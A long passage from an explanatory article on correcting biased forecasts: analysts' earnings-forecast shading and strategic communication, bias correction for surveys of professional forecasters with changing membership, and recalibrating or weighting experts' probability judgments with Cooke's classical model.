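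Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, found the same pattern in 6,813 earnings forecasts that company managers published between 2002 and 2010. The effect of consistency was two to five times that of accuracy. Correcting a forecast can also reverse its meaning. In their example, investors expect earnings of 50 cents, and a manager whose forecasts always run three cents low forecasts 48 cents. Taken literally, this is bad news, but the corrected forecast is 51 cents, so investors should raise their estimate.

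### What an individual offset is worth

In Hilary and Hsu's data, a separate constant for each analyst and company explained 19% of the errors. This figure is more relevant to correcting forecasts than price responses, which show whom investors listen to. Other observable characteristics, such as company size and the analyst's experience, explained almost none of the errors.

Some of that 19% is luck, because fitting an average to n errors absorbs about 1/n of their noise. The sample sizes suggest that a typical pair had about 16 quarters of forecasts. If so, true differences in bias account for about 14% of the variation. If a forecaster has already removed the bias common to all analysts and has eight past errors for one of them, subtracting that analyst's full average error would reduce mean squared error by about 3% on average. Subtracting only 56% of it, as the shrinkage formula prescribes,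 would reduce mean squared error by about 8%, provided that the bias is stable and the noise independent.

Eight quarters is therefore enough for an individual offset to help, but not by much.

### The best estimate when shading varies

Most analysts are neither as regular as A nor as unbiased as B. Suppose an analyst learns that earnings will differ from what investors expected by x cents, where x is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σx. The analyst shades this by s cents and reports

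m = x + s

The shading s is also normal, with mean s̄ and standard deviation σs, and is independent of x. An investor who knows these quantities, but not x or s, wants the estimate of x with the smallest expected squared error.

Subtracting the average shading leaves m − s̄, which equals x plus the unpredictable part of the shading. If the investor multiplies this by a weight k, the expected squared error is

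(1 − k)²σx² + k²σs²

The left-hand term is the cost of ignoring part of the news, and the right-hand term is the cost of believing part of the shading. The sum is smallest at

k = σx² / (σx² + σs²)

and the best estimate is k(m − s̄). Because both variables are normal, no more complicated rule does better.

With σx = 2, σs = 1, s̄ = 3 and a report of m = 5, subtracting the average shading gives 2, the weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the estimate is 1.6 cents. If the analyst always shaded by exactly 3, the estimate would be 2. If the shading had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the weight would be 0.2 and the estimate 0.4. An investor who knows the average shading can subtract it, however large it is, so only unpredictable variation in the shading makes the report less informative.

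If the investor has to estimate s̄ from n past errors, the noise variance grows by a factor of 1 + 1/n, as with any estimated offset, and the weight becomes σx²/(σx² + σs²(1 + 1/n)). The estimate falls from 1.6 to 1.52 if four past errors average 3, and to 1.33 if the record is a single error of 3. With a short record, the investor should therefore be more cautious about the report as well as the offset.

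The formula fails if analysts shade bad news more than good news, which they seem to do. Karamanou (2011), in *On the Determinants of Optimism in Financial Analyst Earnings Forecasts*, estimated that the upward bias was usually several times larger when analysts were forecasting a loss. Suppose shading hides half of any news, good or bad, so that m − s̄ equals x/2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If σx = 2, the best weight is 1 instead of 0.8, because the investor has to reverse the shading as well as allow for noise.

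Analysts can also exaggerate their news. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, studied 1.37 million quarterly forecasts to see how much weight analysts give to their own information. Let c be the consensus and y the analyst's private estimate. The most accurate forecast is hy + (1 − h)c, where h depends on how precise the two are. The analyst publishes ky + (1 − k)c instead, where k is now the weight the analyst chooses. The expected error is then

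(1 − h/k) × (forecast − consensus)

Regressing past errors on the distance from the consensus therefore shows how much to correct. If the consensus is $1.00, the private estimate is $1.20 and h is 0.5, the analyst should forecast $1.10. An analyst who uses a weight of 0.75 publishes $1.15. The formula removes a third of the 15-cent gap from the consensus, which gives $1.10. Subtracting a fixed 5 cents would also work here, but it would overcorrect a forecast of $1.05 and lower a forecast of $0.85, which should be raised.

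Chen and Jiang found that analysts overweighted their own information on average, especially when it was more favourable than the consensus. When it was less favourable, they overweighted it less and sometimes gave it too little weight. A correction based on this research would need different slopes for forecasts above and below the consensus.

### Panels in which only some forecasts are biased

Often nobody knows which analysts are shading. Chiang and colleagues study this problem to measure an earnings surprise, the difference between announced earnings and what investors expected. The usual measure subtracts the consensus forecast from announced earnings, but many investors have discounted the biased forecasts, so the consensus differs from what they expect.

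In an earlier draft, Chiang, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *When everyone misses on the same side*, modelled each forecast as investors' expectation plus noise, with a fixed probability ω that it also contains a bias. The biases vary between analysts around a common level, which changes from one announcement to the next. With many analysts, the correlation between the usual measure and the true surprise approaches

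1 / √(1 + ω²r²)

where r is the standard deviation of the common bias divided by that of the surprise. If half the forecasts are biased and r = 2, the correlation cannot exceed 0.71 however many analysts there are, because the common bias is a shared error.

If all the parameters were known, the best measure of the surprise would be a filter that gives less weight to extreme misses, because these probably come from biased forecasts and contain little information about the surprise. Suppose 70% of forecasts are honest and typically miss by 3 cents, while the other 30% are biased and typically miss by 10 cents. If both kinds of miss are normally distributed around zero, a forecast that misses by 3 cents has about an 83% chance of being honest, but one that misses by 12 cents has only about a 0.5% chance.

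The filter is hard to use because its parameters are hard to estimate. Chiang and colleagues therefore propose a measure with no parameters to estimate, the fraction of misses on the same side. It is the share of forecasts below announced earnings minus the share above, so it runs from −1, when every forecast was too high, to 1, when every forecast was too low.

In one example, two stocks each have six analysts. Investors expect earnings of 10 for both, and both companies announce 14, so the true surprise is 4. The forecasts are −11, −10, 9, 10, 11 and 12 for the first stock and −10, −10, −10, 9, 10 and 11 for the second. The usual measure, announced earnings minus the mean forecast, gives surprises of 10.5 and 14. Using the median instead gives 4.5 and 14.5. Every forecast was too low for both stocks, so the fraction of misses is 1 for each and correctly ranks the two surprises as equal.

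In American data from 1983 to 2011, the fraction of misses explained 4.1% of the variation in returns over the three days around an announcement. The usual measure explained 0.3% when raw and 2.8% when sorted into ten ranks to limit the effect of outliers. In the months after an announcement, buying the stocks for which every forecast had been too low and selling those for which every forecast had been too high returned 3.8%. Buying stocks in the top rank of the usual measure and selling those in the bottom rank returned 1.7%.

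The new measure, the fraction of misses, is better only when bias is large. The 2015 draft proves that, without bias, the usual measure's correlation with the true surprise approaches 1 as the number of analysts grows, while the new measure's correlation stays below 1 because the fraction of misses ignores the size of the errors. The published paper puts the lower bound on the new measure's efficiency, relative to the ideal filter, at up to 50% under plausible assumptions. It also reports that the new measure's advantage is greater for American stocks, where bias may be larger, than for international ones. *How to measure earnings surprises* (Pan and Huang, 2023) also preferred the fraction of misses after adjusting returns for jumps in the stock price.

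None of this can correct a forecast before the announcement, because the fraction of misses can't be calculated until the outcome is known. Until then, the second stock has three forecasts near −10 and three near 10, and we can't tell which group is honest without the analysts' past errors or some knowledge of their motives.

### When the analyst expects the correction

An analyst who shades forecasts on purpose knows that investors may correct for it, just as a building promoter may expect officials to add to his cost estimate. The discussion so far has assumed that shading does not depend on how readers respond to it.

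*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model of this situation. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then acts on it in a way that affects them both. The two want somewhat different actions, and the message affects their payoffs only through what the receiver does.

Suppose earnings are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1, and an analyst wants investors' estimate to be 10 cents above the truth. The analyst will always add 10 cents more than investors subtract, so no fixed correction can be stable.

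Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. In the earnings example, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, with the boundary at 30 cents. Investors who hear "low" estimate 15 cents, the middle of the lower interval, and those who hear "high" estimate 65 cents. An analyst who knows that earnings will be exactly 30 cents would like investors to believe 40. Since 40 is equally far from 15 and 65, the analyst has no reason to prefer either message. The analyst prefers "low" if earnings will be below 30 cents and "high" if they will be above.

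These vague reports still reduce the root mean squared error from about 29 cents to 18. Investors learn more in the most informative equilibrium when their preferences are closer to the analyst's. If the analyst wanted investors to overestimate by 25 cents or more, no message would carry any information. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

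Real analysts publish exact numbers, and investors do learn from them. One likely reason is that the company soon announces its earnings, and an analyst whose forecast was far off may lose reputation.

Suppose an analyst gains 6 units for every cent by which a forecast raises investors' estimate, but loses s² units by shading the forecast upward by s cents. If investors subtract a constant from each forecast, the analyst's net gain from shading is 6s − s², which is largest at s = 3. Investors who know this subtract three cents and recover the analyst's honest forecast. The analyst still has reason to shade, because investors would subtract three cents from an honest forecast too. Any investor who takes published forecasts literally will be three cents too optimistic.

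Statistical correction still works here. The analyst shades the forecast deliberately and fully expects readers to correct for it, but the errors still average three cents, so a forecaster can learn the size of the correction from the record. This works only if the analyst always has room to exaggerate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyzes a scale with a maximum, where senders with low values still reveal them through inflated messages, but senders with high values cluster together, so their messages don't fully reveal their values. A stock rating that stops at "strong buy" might work this way.

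### Why it can pay to respond less than the data suggest

The offset is not enough when analysts differ in how much they gain from shading. In the example, an analyst who gains 4 units for each cent shades by 2 cents, and one who gains 8 shades by 4. An investor who can't tell them apart doesn't know how large the shading is, as in the formula for k. The weight investors give the forecast also affects the shading. If they raise their estimate by only half a cent for each extra cent in the forecast, the analyst gains half as much from shading and shades half as much.

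Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what the receiver should do. (This is Alex Frankel, not the author of the study of budget forecasts.) They had applications such as search rankings and test scores in mind, but their model fits forecasts as well. Suppose a receiver puts weight w on reports, and a source with the true value x reports x + wg, where g is the source's tendency to exaggerate. Let x and g be independent, each with a variance of 1. After the receiver removes the average shading, the mean squared error is

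(1 − w)² + w⁴

| How the receiver sets the weight | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reports | 0 | 1.00 |
| Relies on data from before sources began to exaggerate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates the weight from new data until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.289 |

A receiver who uses a weight of 1 because the reports used to be honest does no better than one who ignores the reports. Re-estimating the weight as the data change eventually leads to 0.68, where the regression estimate equals the weight already in use. A slightly lower weight is better because it makes every source exaggerate less. It is also slightly worse for the existing reports, but that loss is negligible compared with the gain because 0.68 is the best weight for those reports.

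If the receiver uses a weight of 0.59, a regression on the resulting reports would give a weight of 0.74. Switching to 0.74 after the reports had come in would reduce the error further, to 0.258. But sources who expected the switch would exaggerate more, so the receiver has to commit to 0.59 in advance and keep to it. Frankel and Kartik stress that this underweighting is not a correction for small samples. A receiver with millions of past outcomes would still gain from it, and one with only a few would have to shrink the estimate as well.

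When the tendency to exaggerate is unrelated to the true value, the best weight to commit to is at least about 79% of the weight that re-estimation leads to, however easily sources can manipulate their reports. The best weight can exceed 1 when the sources with the worst news exaggerate most, because their exaggeration narrows the differences between reports.

Sources must also notice the commitment. One investor among thousands cannot change what analysts gain from shading, and would only lose accuracy by underweighting their forecasts. Frankel and Kartik regard the re-estimated weight as a description of a competitive market. Their advice suits a receiver whose decisions matter to the source, such as a large client that pays analysts according to its corrected view of their forecasts.

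### Evidence that analysts anticipate correction

Analysts who shade their forecasts to influence investors should do so less where investors detect it, while unintentional errors shouldn't depend on whether investors correct them. Karamanou tested this with American quarterly forecasts from late 1996 to mid-2000.

For each company, she estimated the analysts' bias from their past errors. She then used 30 quarters of share price reactions to earnings announcements to estimate how much of the bias investors had already removed. On average they had removed about a third of it, though for the median company it was only about 7%. She could reject the hypothesis that investors made no adjustment in nine of the 15 quarters, and that they adjusted fully in ten.

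The bias was smaller where investors adjusted more, as the theory predicts, but the effect is small. She estimates that going from no adjustment to full adjustment would lower the bias by about 12% of its average and change the next quarter's actual forecast error by about 3% of that average.

The evidence is also fragile. The quarterly samples had between 69 and 178 companies, and the estimates of investors' adjustment had a standard deviation ten times their mean. That much noise would hide most of a real effect. But the estimated biases are also used to calculate investors' adjustment, so errors in those estimates could create a spurious relationship. When Karamanou measured how far investors adjusted for the whole predictable error, which includes analysts' slow reaction to past earnings, she found no relationship with later errors. She takes this to mean that only the added bias is intentional.

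Chen and Jiang's evidence also suggests that analysts shade their forecasts on purpose. In their data, analysts were more likely to weight information optimistically when their employer would later underwrite securities for the company. They weighted information more accurately early in their careers, when mistakes do more damage to a reputation, and close to the earnings announcement, when people are more likely to remember a bad forecast. There is no obvious reason why an unconscious bias would vary with these incentives.

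Hilary and Hsu found that analysts lowballed more when institutions such as pension funds owned more of a company's shares, even though institutional investors are probably better at correcting forecasts. This apparent conflict with Karamanou's result may arise because the two kinds of shading have different targets. An optimistic forecast meant to raise the share price works only if investors believe it, whereas a low forecast meant to please managers works even if investors see through it, because managers still get to beat the published number. Analysts also risk less by lowballing when investors are sophisticated, because those investors don't hold a predictable error against them.

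The study's other results fit this explanation. The link between consistency and price response was about two and a half times as strong for companies with high institutional ownership as for those with low institutional ownership. Analysts who lowballed more were more consistent but less accurate, and consistent analysts were less likely to move to a smaller brokerage. Accuracy made little difference to such moves, but it mattered almost as much as consistency for a place on *Institutional Investor* magazine's list of star analysts. Professional money managers vote on that list.

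When readers correct for shading, they can therefore reduce one kind while leaving another in place or encouraging it. To judge whether an offset will last, a forecaster needs to know whom the analyst is trying to please by shading.

Even the direction of the bias can change. Heater, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Winning is not enough*, report that analysts' forecasts were on average one to two cents too high in the 1990s but one to two cents too low in the 2010s. Over the same period, the average stock return around earnings announcements fell, as one would expect if investors had learned to give less weight to beating a low forecast. A correction that subtracted 1.5 cents, learned from the 1990s and still applied in the 2010s, would have turned forecasts 1.5 cents too low into forecasts 3 cents too low, quadrupling the squared bias.

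## Correcting economic surveys whose members come and go

The average forecast from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters has a long record, but most members' individual records are short and full of gaps because economists join, skip quarters, leave and sometimes return. Analysts therefore usually correct the average rather than the individual forecasts.

In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, Capistrán and Timmermann (2008) measured this turnover in the survey's inflation forecasts. Among members who took part at least 75% of the time, someone who answered one quarter had an 84% chance of answering the next. Among the rest, someone who missed a quarter had a 3% chance of answering the next.

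Long unbroken records are therefore rare. Even a frequent member who answers today has about a 4% chance of answering in all of the next 19 quarters. If two infrequent members decide independently whether to answer, both would answer in fewer than 1% of quarters.

Turnover makes it hard to estimate a separate weight for each member, because the best weights depend on how the members' errors are correlated. Two economists who make the same mistakes should get less combined weight than two who err independently. Two members' errors can be compared only in quarters when both answered, and a panel of 20 has 190 pairs to compare.

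A separate offset for each respondent can also mix personal bias with errors that nearly everyone made. Someone who answered only in 2021, when nearly everyone underestimated inflation, will appear to have a strong downward bias, and we can't tell from their record how much of it was personal.

### Estimated weights and the plain mean

In 1984, Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan proposed estimating the weights by regressing past outcomes on the members' forecasts. They considered three versions:

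- The full regression is outcome = ω₀ + ω₁f₁ + … + ω_N f_N + residual, where f₁ to f_N are the forecasts, ω₁ to ω_N their weights and ω₀ a constant.
- The no-constant regression leaves out ω₀.
- The sum-to-one regression leaves out ω₀ and forces the weights to add up to 1.

The constant in the full regression absorbs any steady bias. The sum-to-one regression assumes there is no such bias, so it can't remove one that all the members share.

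All three methods need a block of quarters in which the same people answered, so the forecaster has to drop members with gaps in their records. The plain mean uses every answer and requires no estimation. It is also the best weighted average if the forecasts are unbiased, equally accurate and equally correlated with one another.

### Correcting the mean with two parameters

Capistrán and Timmermann keep the plain mean and adjust it:

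corrected forecast = α + β × mean forecast

They estimate α and β by regressing past outcomes on past mean forecasts, which is the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression applied to a panel's average. With α = −0.4, β = 0.9 and a mean forecast of 3.0, the corrected forecast is −0.4 + 2.7 = 2.3. The size of the correction depends on the forecast, so a mean forecast of 1.0 is lowered by 0.5 and one of 6.0 by 1.0.

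The constant α removes the average of the members' biases, however much they differ. If three members have biases of 2, 0 and −0.5, their mean forecast is 0.5 too high, so α only has to correct for that 0.5.

The slope β corrects forecasts that vary too much or too little. Suppose each forecast is a common signal with variance σ_F² plus independent noise with variance σ_ε². Averaging N forecasts leaves some of the noise in, and the best slope is

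β = Nσ_F² / (σ_ε² + Nσ_F²)

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, β is 0.9 with 36 members and 0.8 with 16. The slope can also exceed 1. When members have different information, each may sensibly forecast close to the usual outcome to allow for what they don't know. Their average is then too cautious, because the group knows more than any one member.

The method is optimal if the members differ only in their constant biases. If some members are more accurate than others, it wastes information by weighting them equally.

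The proof also assumes a fixed panel. Suppose half the members forecast 1 too high and the rest are unbiased. The right correction is to subtract 0.5 from the mean, but in a quarter when only the biased half answers, the corrected mean will still be 0.5 too high. This matters less if turnover is unrelated to bias. Capistrán and Timmermann found very little evidence that inaccurate members were more likely to leave, though they did not directly test whether turnover was related to bias.

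### What extra coefficients cost

Capistrán and Timmermann compared the methods on simulated data. The table gives each method's squared error for a complete panel of 20 forecasters, as a multiple of the plain mean's squared error.

| Method | No bias, 50 periods | No bias, 200 periods | Half biased, 50 periods | Half biased, 200 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 1.79 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 0.78 |
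| Sum-to-one regression | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Regression weights shrunk towards equality | 1.32 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Corrected mean | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The simulation without bias was designed to suit the plain mean, so the losses there come almost entirely from estimation. A standard result predicts their size. If forecasts and errors are normally distributed and independent over time, estimating a constant and k slopes from n past outcomes multiplies expected squared error by

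(n + 1)(n − 2) / [n(n − k − 2)]

With k = 0 this is 1 + 1/n, the value for a simple offset. With 50 outcomes it is about 1.04 for the corrected mean, which has one slope, and about 1.75 for the full regression, which has 20 slopes. Both values are close to the simulated results.

Bias accounts for little of the corrected mean's gain in the other simulation. With 50 periods, the same design gave 0.75 without bias and 0.72 with it. Most of the improvement came from β, because averaging had made the forecasts too cautious.

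Estimated weights can be more accurate than the corrected mean when the panel is small, the record is long and some forecasters track the outcome more closely than others. In a simulation of such a panel, with four forecasters and 200 periods, the squared error was 0.82 times the plain mean's for the no-constant regression and 0.85 times for the corrected mean.

In the next simulation, forecasters came and went at the rates found in the real survey. In about a third of periods, too few members had long unbroken records for the regressions, so the plain mean was used instead. Filling the gaps with estimates of what absent members would have forecast improved the results only modestly. The corrected mean remained the best method overall.

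### The test on 14 American series

Capistrán and Timmermann next tested the methods on 14 variables from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with data going back to 1981. They estimated the coefficients from the first 30 forecasts, re-estimated them each quarter, and scored the results against the first published figures.

The Granger-Ramanathan regressions all did worse than the plain mean, in some cases by a wide margin, even with shrunken weights or filled gaps. The best method used the Schwarz information criterion, which penalises every estimated coefficient, to choose between the plain and corrected means each quarter. It beat the plain mean on close to half of the series, including consumer prices, Treasury bill rates and unemployment.

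The criterion requires strong evidence when the record is short. With 30 past outcomes, it selects the corrected mean only if the two extra coefficients reduce squared error in the past data by about 20%. With 100 outcomes, a reduction of about 9% is enough. On the other series, where the method did not beat the plain mean, it may have tied, because the criterion can select the plain mean itself. The paper does not test whether any of the differences are statistically significant.

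The results also depend on judgement calls, such as how many consecutive forecasts a member must have made to be included in the regressions. Capistrán and Timmermann required 10 and found that requiring 20 made little difference. Hoornweg and Franses (2013) used an algorithm to update many such choices as new data arrived, and reported lower and more consistent errors.

Liu and Vasnev recently repeated part of the comparison under conditions that should favour treating members individually. They took unemployment forecasts from 2000 to 2019 and kept only six members, each of whom had answered in at least 70 of the 80 quarters. Squared error was still 3% higher with estimated weights than with the plain mean, and 21% higher when each member was corrected before averaging.

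### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Using the best weights instead of equal weights usually reduces error only slightly, even if the forecaster knows the best weights exactly. Suppose two economists make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a squared error of 0.600, 4% lower than the 0.625 from equal weights.

Economists also share errors, because they all miss the same oil shock or banking crisis. If such surprises add an error with variance 2 to both forecasts, the squared errors become 2.600 and 2.625, and the improvement shrinks to 1%. Estimating the weight from 30 past outcomes would raise expected squared error by more than 3%, so the forecaster should keep the equal weights.

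Shrinkage, described earlier for offsets, can also pull estimated weights towards equality. In a scheme that Capistrán and Timmermann take from Stock and Watson (2004), the share of each regression weight that survives is

1 − κN / (n − N − 2)

or zero if this is negative, where κ sets the strength of the pull. With κ = 1 and 20 forecasters, the share is 29% after 50 periods and 89% after 200.

This limits the damage from badly estimated weights, as the table shows, but it also pulls the forecast towards a mean that may be biased. In the simulation with biased forecasters and 50 periods, the shrunken weights barely beat the plain mean, while the corrected mean beat it by 28%.

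### Subtracting only the average bias

Issler and Lima (2009), in *A panel data approach to economic forecasting*, propose a simpler correction, the bias-corrected average forecast. They estimate the panel's average bias and subtract it from the mean forecast.

A simple model shows what this achieves. Let each member's error be the sum of a constant personal bias, a surprise that nobody could foresee, with variance σ_u², and individual noise with variance σ_v². Averaging N members divides the noise variance by N. Estimating the average bias from T past periods adds the usual factor, so the corrected mean has an expected squared error of

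(σ_u² + σ_v²/N)(1 + 1/T)

With σ_u² = 1 and σ_v² = 4, the mean squared error is 2.20 for four members and ten periods, 1.21 for 40 members and ten periods, and 1.11 for 40 members and 100 periods. The minimum is 1, because no correction can remove the surprises. Issler and Lima prove that their forecast matches the accuracy of the best possible forecast in the limit, which requires many periods to estimate the bias accurately and many members to average out the noise.

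They also provide a test of whether the average bias is zero, but the test has to allow for the surprises that all members share. Forty members answering for ten quarters supply 400 errors. With the variances above, the standard error of the average bias is about 0.33. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.11, which would make it easier to mistake chance for bias.

Issler and Lima's bias-corrected average forecast is the two-parameter correction with β fixed at 1. Suppose that in the earlier example, where α = −0.4 and β = 0.9, the mean forecasts averaged 2.5. They would have been 0.65 too high on average, so Issler and Lima's method would correct a forecast of 3.0 to 2.35, almost the same as the 2.3 from the two-parameter correction. For a forecast of 6.0, their method gives 5.35 and the two-parameter correction gives 5.0.

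Fixing the slope β at 1 halves the error added by estimation, from about 4% of squared error to 2% with 50 outcomes. If forecasts are a common signal plus noise, fixing it also does little harm in a large panel, because the best slope approaches 1 as members are added. Estimating the slope is more useful when the panel is small or its average is too cautious.

### Learned corrections in the inflation surge

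Issler and Lima's guarantee covers stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, but the behaviour of inflation changed after 2020. According to *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), forecasts of 2021 American consumer price inflation in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89% across that year's surveys. This was well below the outcome, even though forecasters had seen most of the year's inflation by the last survey. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) documents large errors among households, professional forecasters and policymakers, so averaging across these groups would not have solved the problem.

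An offset learned from these errors would have arrived too late. The error of a twelve-month forecast made in July 2021 became known only in August 2022. By then the professionals had caught up. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) reports that their twelve-month forecasts from the third quarter of 2022 had a root mean squared error of 0.5 percentage points. Adding 2 points to those forecasts, to make up for earlier underestimates, would have at least tripled that error.

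An independent benchmark, like those for company earnings, can be used to estimate bias before outcomes are known. The website *Bias Tracker* compares the survey's median forecasts of inflation and growth with those of a machine-learning model. But a model trained on earlier decades may also be wrong in a new economic regime.

Learned corrections did fail in South Korea. In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Seong and Lee (2025) studied forecasts by a single central bank. The forecasts tended to be too high when inflation was below the bank's target and too low when it was above, so the bias changed sign when inflation crossed the target. An average of past errors is slow to reflect such a change and can push the forecast in the wrong direction.

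From 2020 to mid-2024, correcting forecasts by the average of recent errors raised the root mean squared error by 21% to 30% at all four horizons studied. Seong and Lee also estimated separate offsets for inflation above and below the target, to account for the bias changing sign. At two quarters ahead, these offsets lowered the error by 22% from 2016 to 2019 but raised it by 28% afterwards.

American results are less discouraging. In a March 2026 version of his paper, Croushore simulated corrections to the Survey of Professional Forecasters' inflation forecasts from 1976 to 2024. Some lowered the root mean squared error by 5% or more, but none of the improvements was statistically significant.

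Liu and Vasnev's method adds back half of the latest error. From 2022 to mid-2025, it lowered the root mean squared error of one-quarter-ahead consumer price forecasts by 11% when it used the latest error available at the time. The reduction was 30% when it used an error that forecasters could not yet have known, because the official figure came out after the survey.

Under the same realistic timing, the method would have raised the error by 20% from 2000 to 2019, when the previous miss was a poor guide to the next one. Liu and Vasnev also tried using past data, leaving out 2020 to 2022, to estimate what share of the previous miss to add back. This raised the error by 10% in the recent period, although any fixed share from 0.1 to 0.7 would have lowered it. The share estimated from the older data was almost certainly negative, so the method corrected in the wrong direction.

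Their simulations made errors strongly persistent for 60 periods and then much less so. In the first 12 periods after the change, adding back half of the latest error raised mean squared error by 14%, while adding back a share learned from all past data raised it by 35%. Over the remaining 48 periods, the learned share still raised it by 19%, because the method kept averaging in data from before the change.

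## Correcting experts' probabilities with questions whose answers are known

An offset works for forecasts of inflation or earnings, but not for probabilities. If an expert's probabilities run 15 points too high on average, subtracting 15 points from a forecast of 5% gives −10%. Statisticians avoid this by correcting the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which can take any value. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has about 1.4 and 5% about −2.9.

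### Recalibration in log-odds

Recalibration maps stated probabilities to the frequencies with which such events have occurred. The simplest version is a straight line:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The term a removes a bias towards yes or no. With a = −0.7 and b = 1, the correction subtracts 0.7 from the log-odds, which roughly halves the odds. A stated probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes about 67%, or 2 to 1. Stated probabilities of 50% and 5% become about 33% and 2.5%.

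The slope b corrects over- or underconfidence. With a = 0 and b = 0.6, 95% becomes 85% and 5% becomes 15%, while 50% is unchanged. A slope above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, so b = 1.5 turns 80% into 89%.

A logistic regression of past outcomes on stated log-odds estimates both a and b. It needs more resolved questions when the events are rarer. If b is known to be 1, the break-even rule is roughly that estimating a helps once the number of resolved questions exceeds 1/[a²p(1−p)], where p is the typical true probability. For a lean of a = 0.7, that is about 8 questions when p is near 50%, 43 when it is 5%, and more than 200 when it is 1%. Rare events nearly always fail to happen, whether or not the expert exaggerates their probability, so each outcome reveals little about the exaggeration.

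### Cooke's classical model

Many expert panels have no track record. Governments ask specialists how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, or how likely a volcano is to erupt, because nobody has the data to calculate the answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s to give such panels a small track record at the time they are consulted.

The analyst first writes roughly ten test questions from the experts' field, with answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, every expert states three values. The true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest.

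These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the analyst compares these shares, p, with the observed shares, s, over N questions:

T = 2N × the sum over bins of s × ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives the score for some possible results from ten questions.

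| True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0.001 |

A second score measures informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with the spread of plausible answers. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. The analyst then produces the combined forecast for the questions of interest by averaging the experts' probability distributions with these weights.

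Suppose three experts have the first three calibration scores in the table and informativeness scores of 1, 2 and 3. Without a cut-off, their weights are about 77%, 23% and less than 1%. The third expert gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds and informativeness scores vary much less.

### Why the model reweights experts instead of shifting their answers

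Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, warn that the word "calibration" misleads engineers, who expect the analyst to adjust experts as they would adjust an instrument. In the classical model, the analyst leaves each expert's answers unchanged and adjusts only the weight given to each expert.

One reason is that the test questions come in different units. Colson and Cooke ask how anyone could add an error in bacterial colonies to an error in micrograms of nitrogen per litre. The bins avoid this problem because a true answer above an expert's 95% value means the same thing in any unit. Another reason is that ten questions would give only a noisy estimate of any shift.

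But the model gives almost no weight to experts whose answers would be useful if corrected. For the expert in the last row of the table, all ten true answers fell between the expert's middle and highest values. This expert's answers are consistently too low, like those of the analyst whose earnings forecasts were always three cents short, and could be corrected by raising them.

Weighting also cannot remove an error that all the experts share. Calleo reanalysed a study of political violence in which all 15 experts who had answered every test question had calibration scores below 0.001. The model gave 98% of the weight to the least badly calibrated of them.

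### Do the weights help on new questions?

In an early comparison, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the weights were set and judged on the same questions, using the same score.

Analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions of real interest, so researchers later tested performance weights by setting them on some of the questions with known answers and judging them on the rest. Colson and Cooke held out every possible fifth of the questions in turn and found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies.

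The measure of success was again calibration times informativeness, and the whole gain came from informativeness. Calibration was somewhat worse with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). With ten test questions, only two are left for judging the result. If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, both answers will still fall inside them about half the time, so this test often misses overconfidence.

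Earlier tests had been less favourable to performance weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and predicted it with weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the sample to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails, so the two experts deserve equal weight. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The weighted forecast then gives the removed tail a probability of 32%, while equal weights would give it 50%.

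The bias is real, and holding out two questions at a time doesn't remove it. If both are tails, the first expert looks 16 times as good. Clemen pooled the predictions for all the removed questions before scoring them, which probably matters more because it makes poor calibration easier to detect than it is with two questions. The dispute is therefore partly about whether narrower ranges are worth some loss of calibration.

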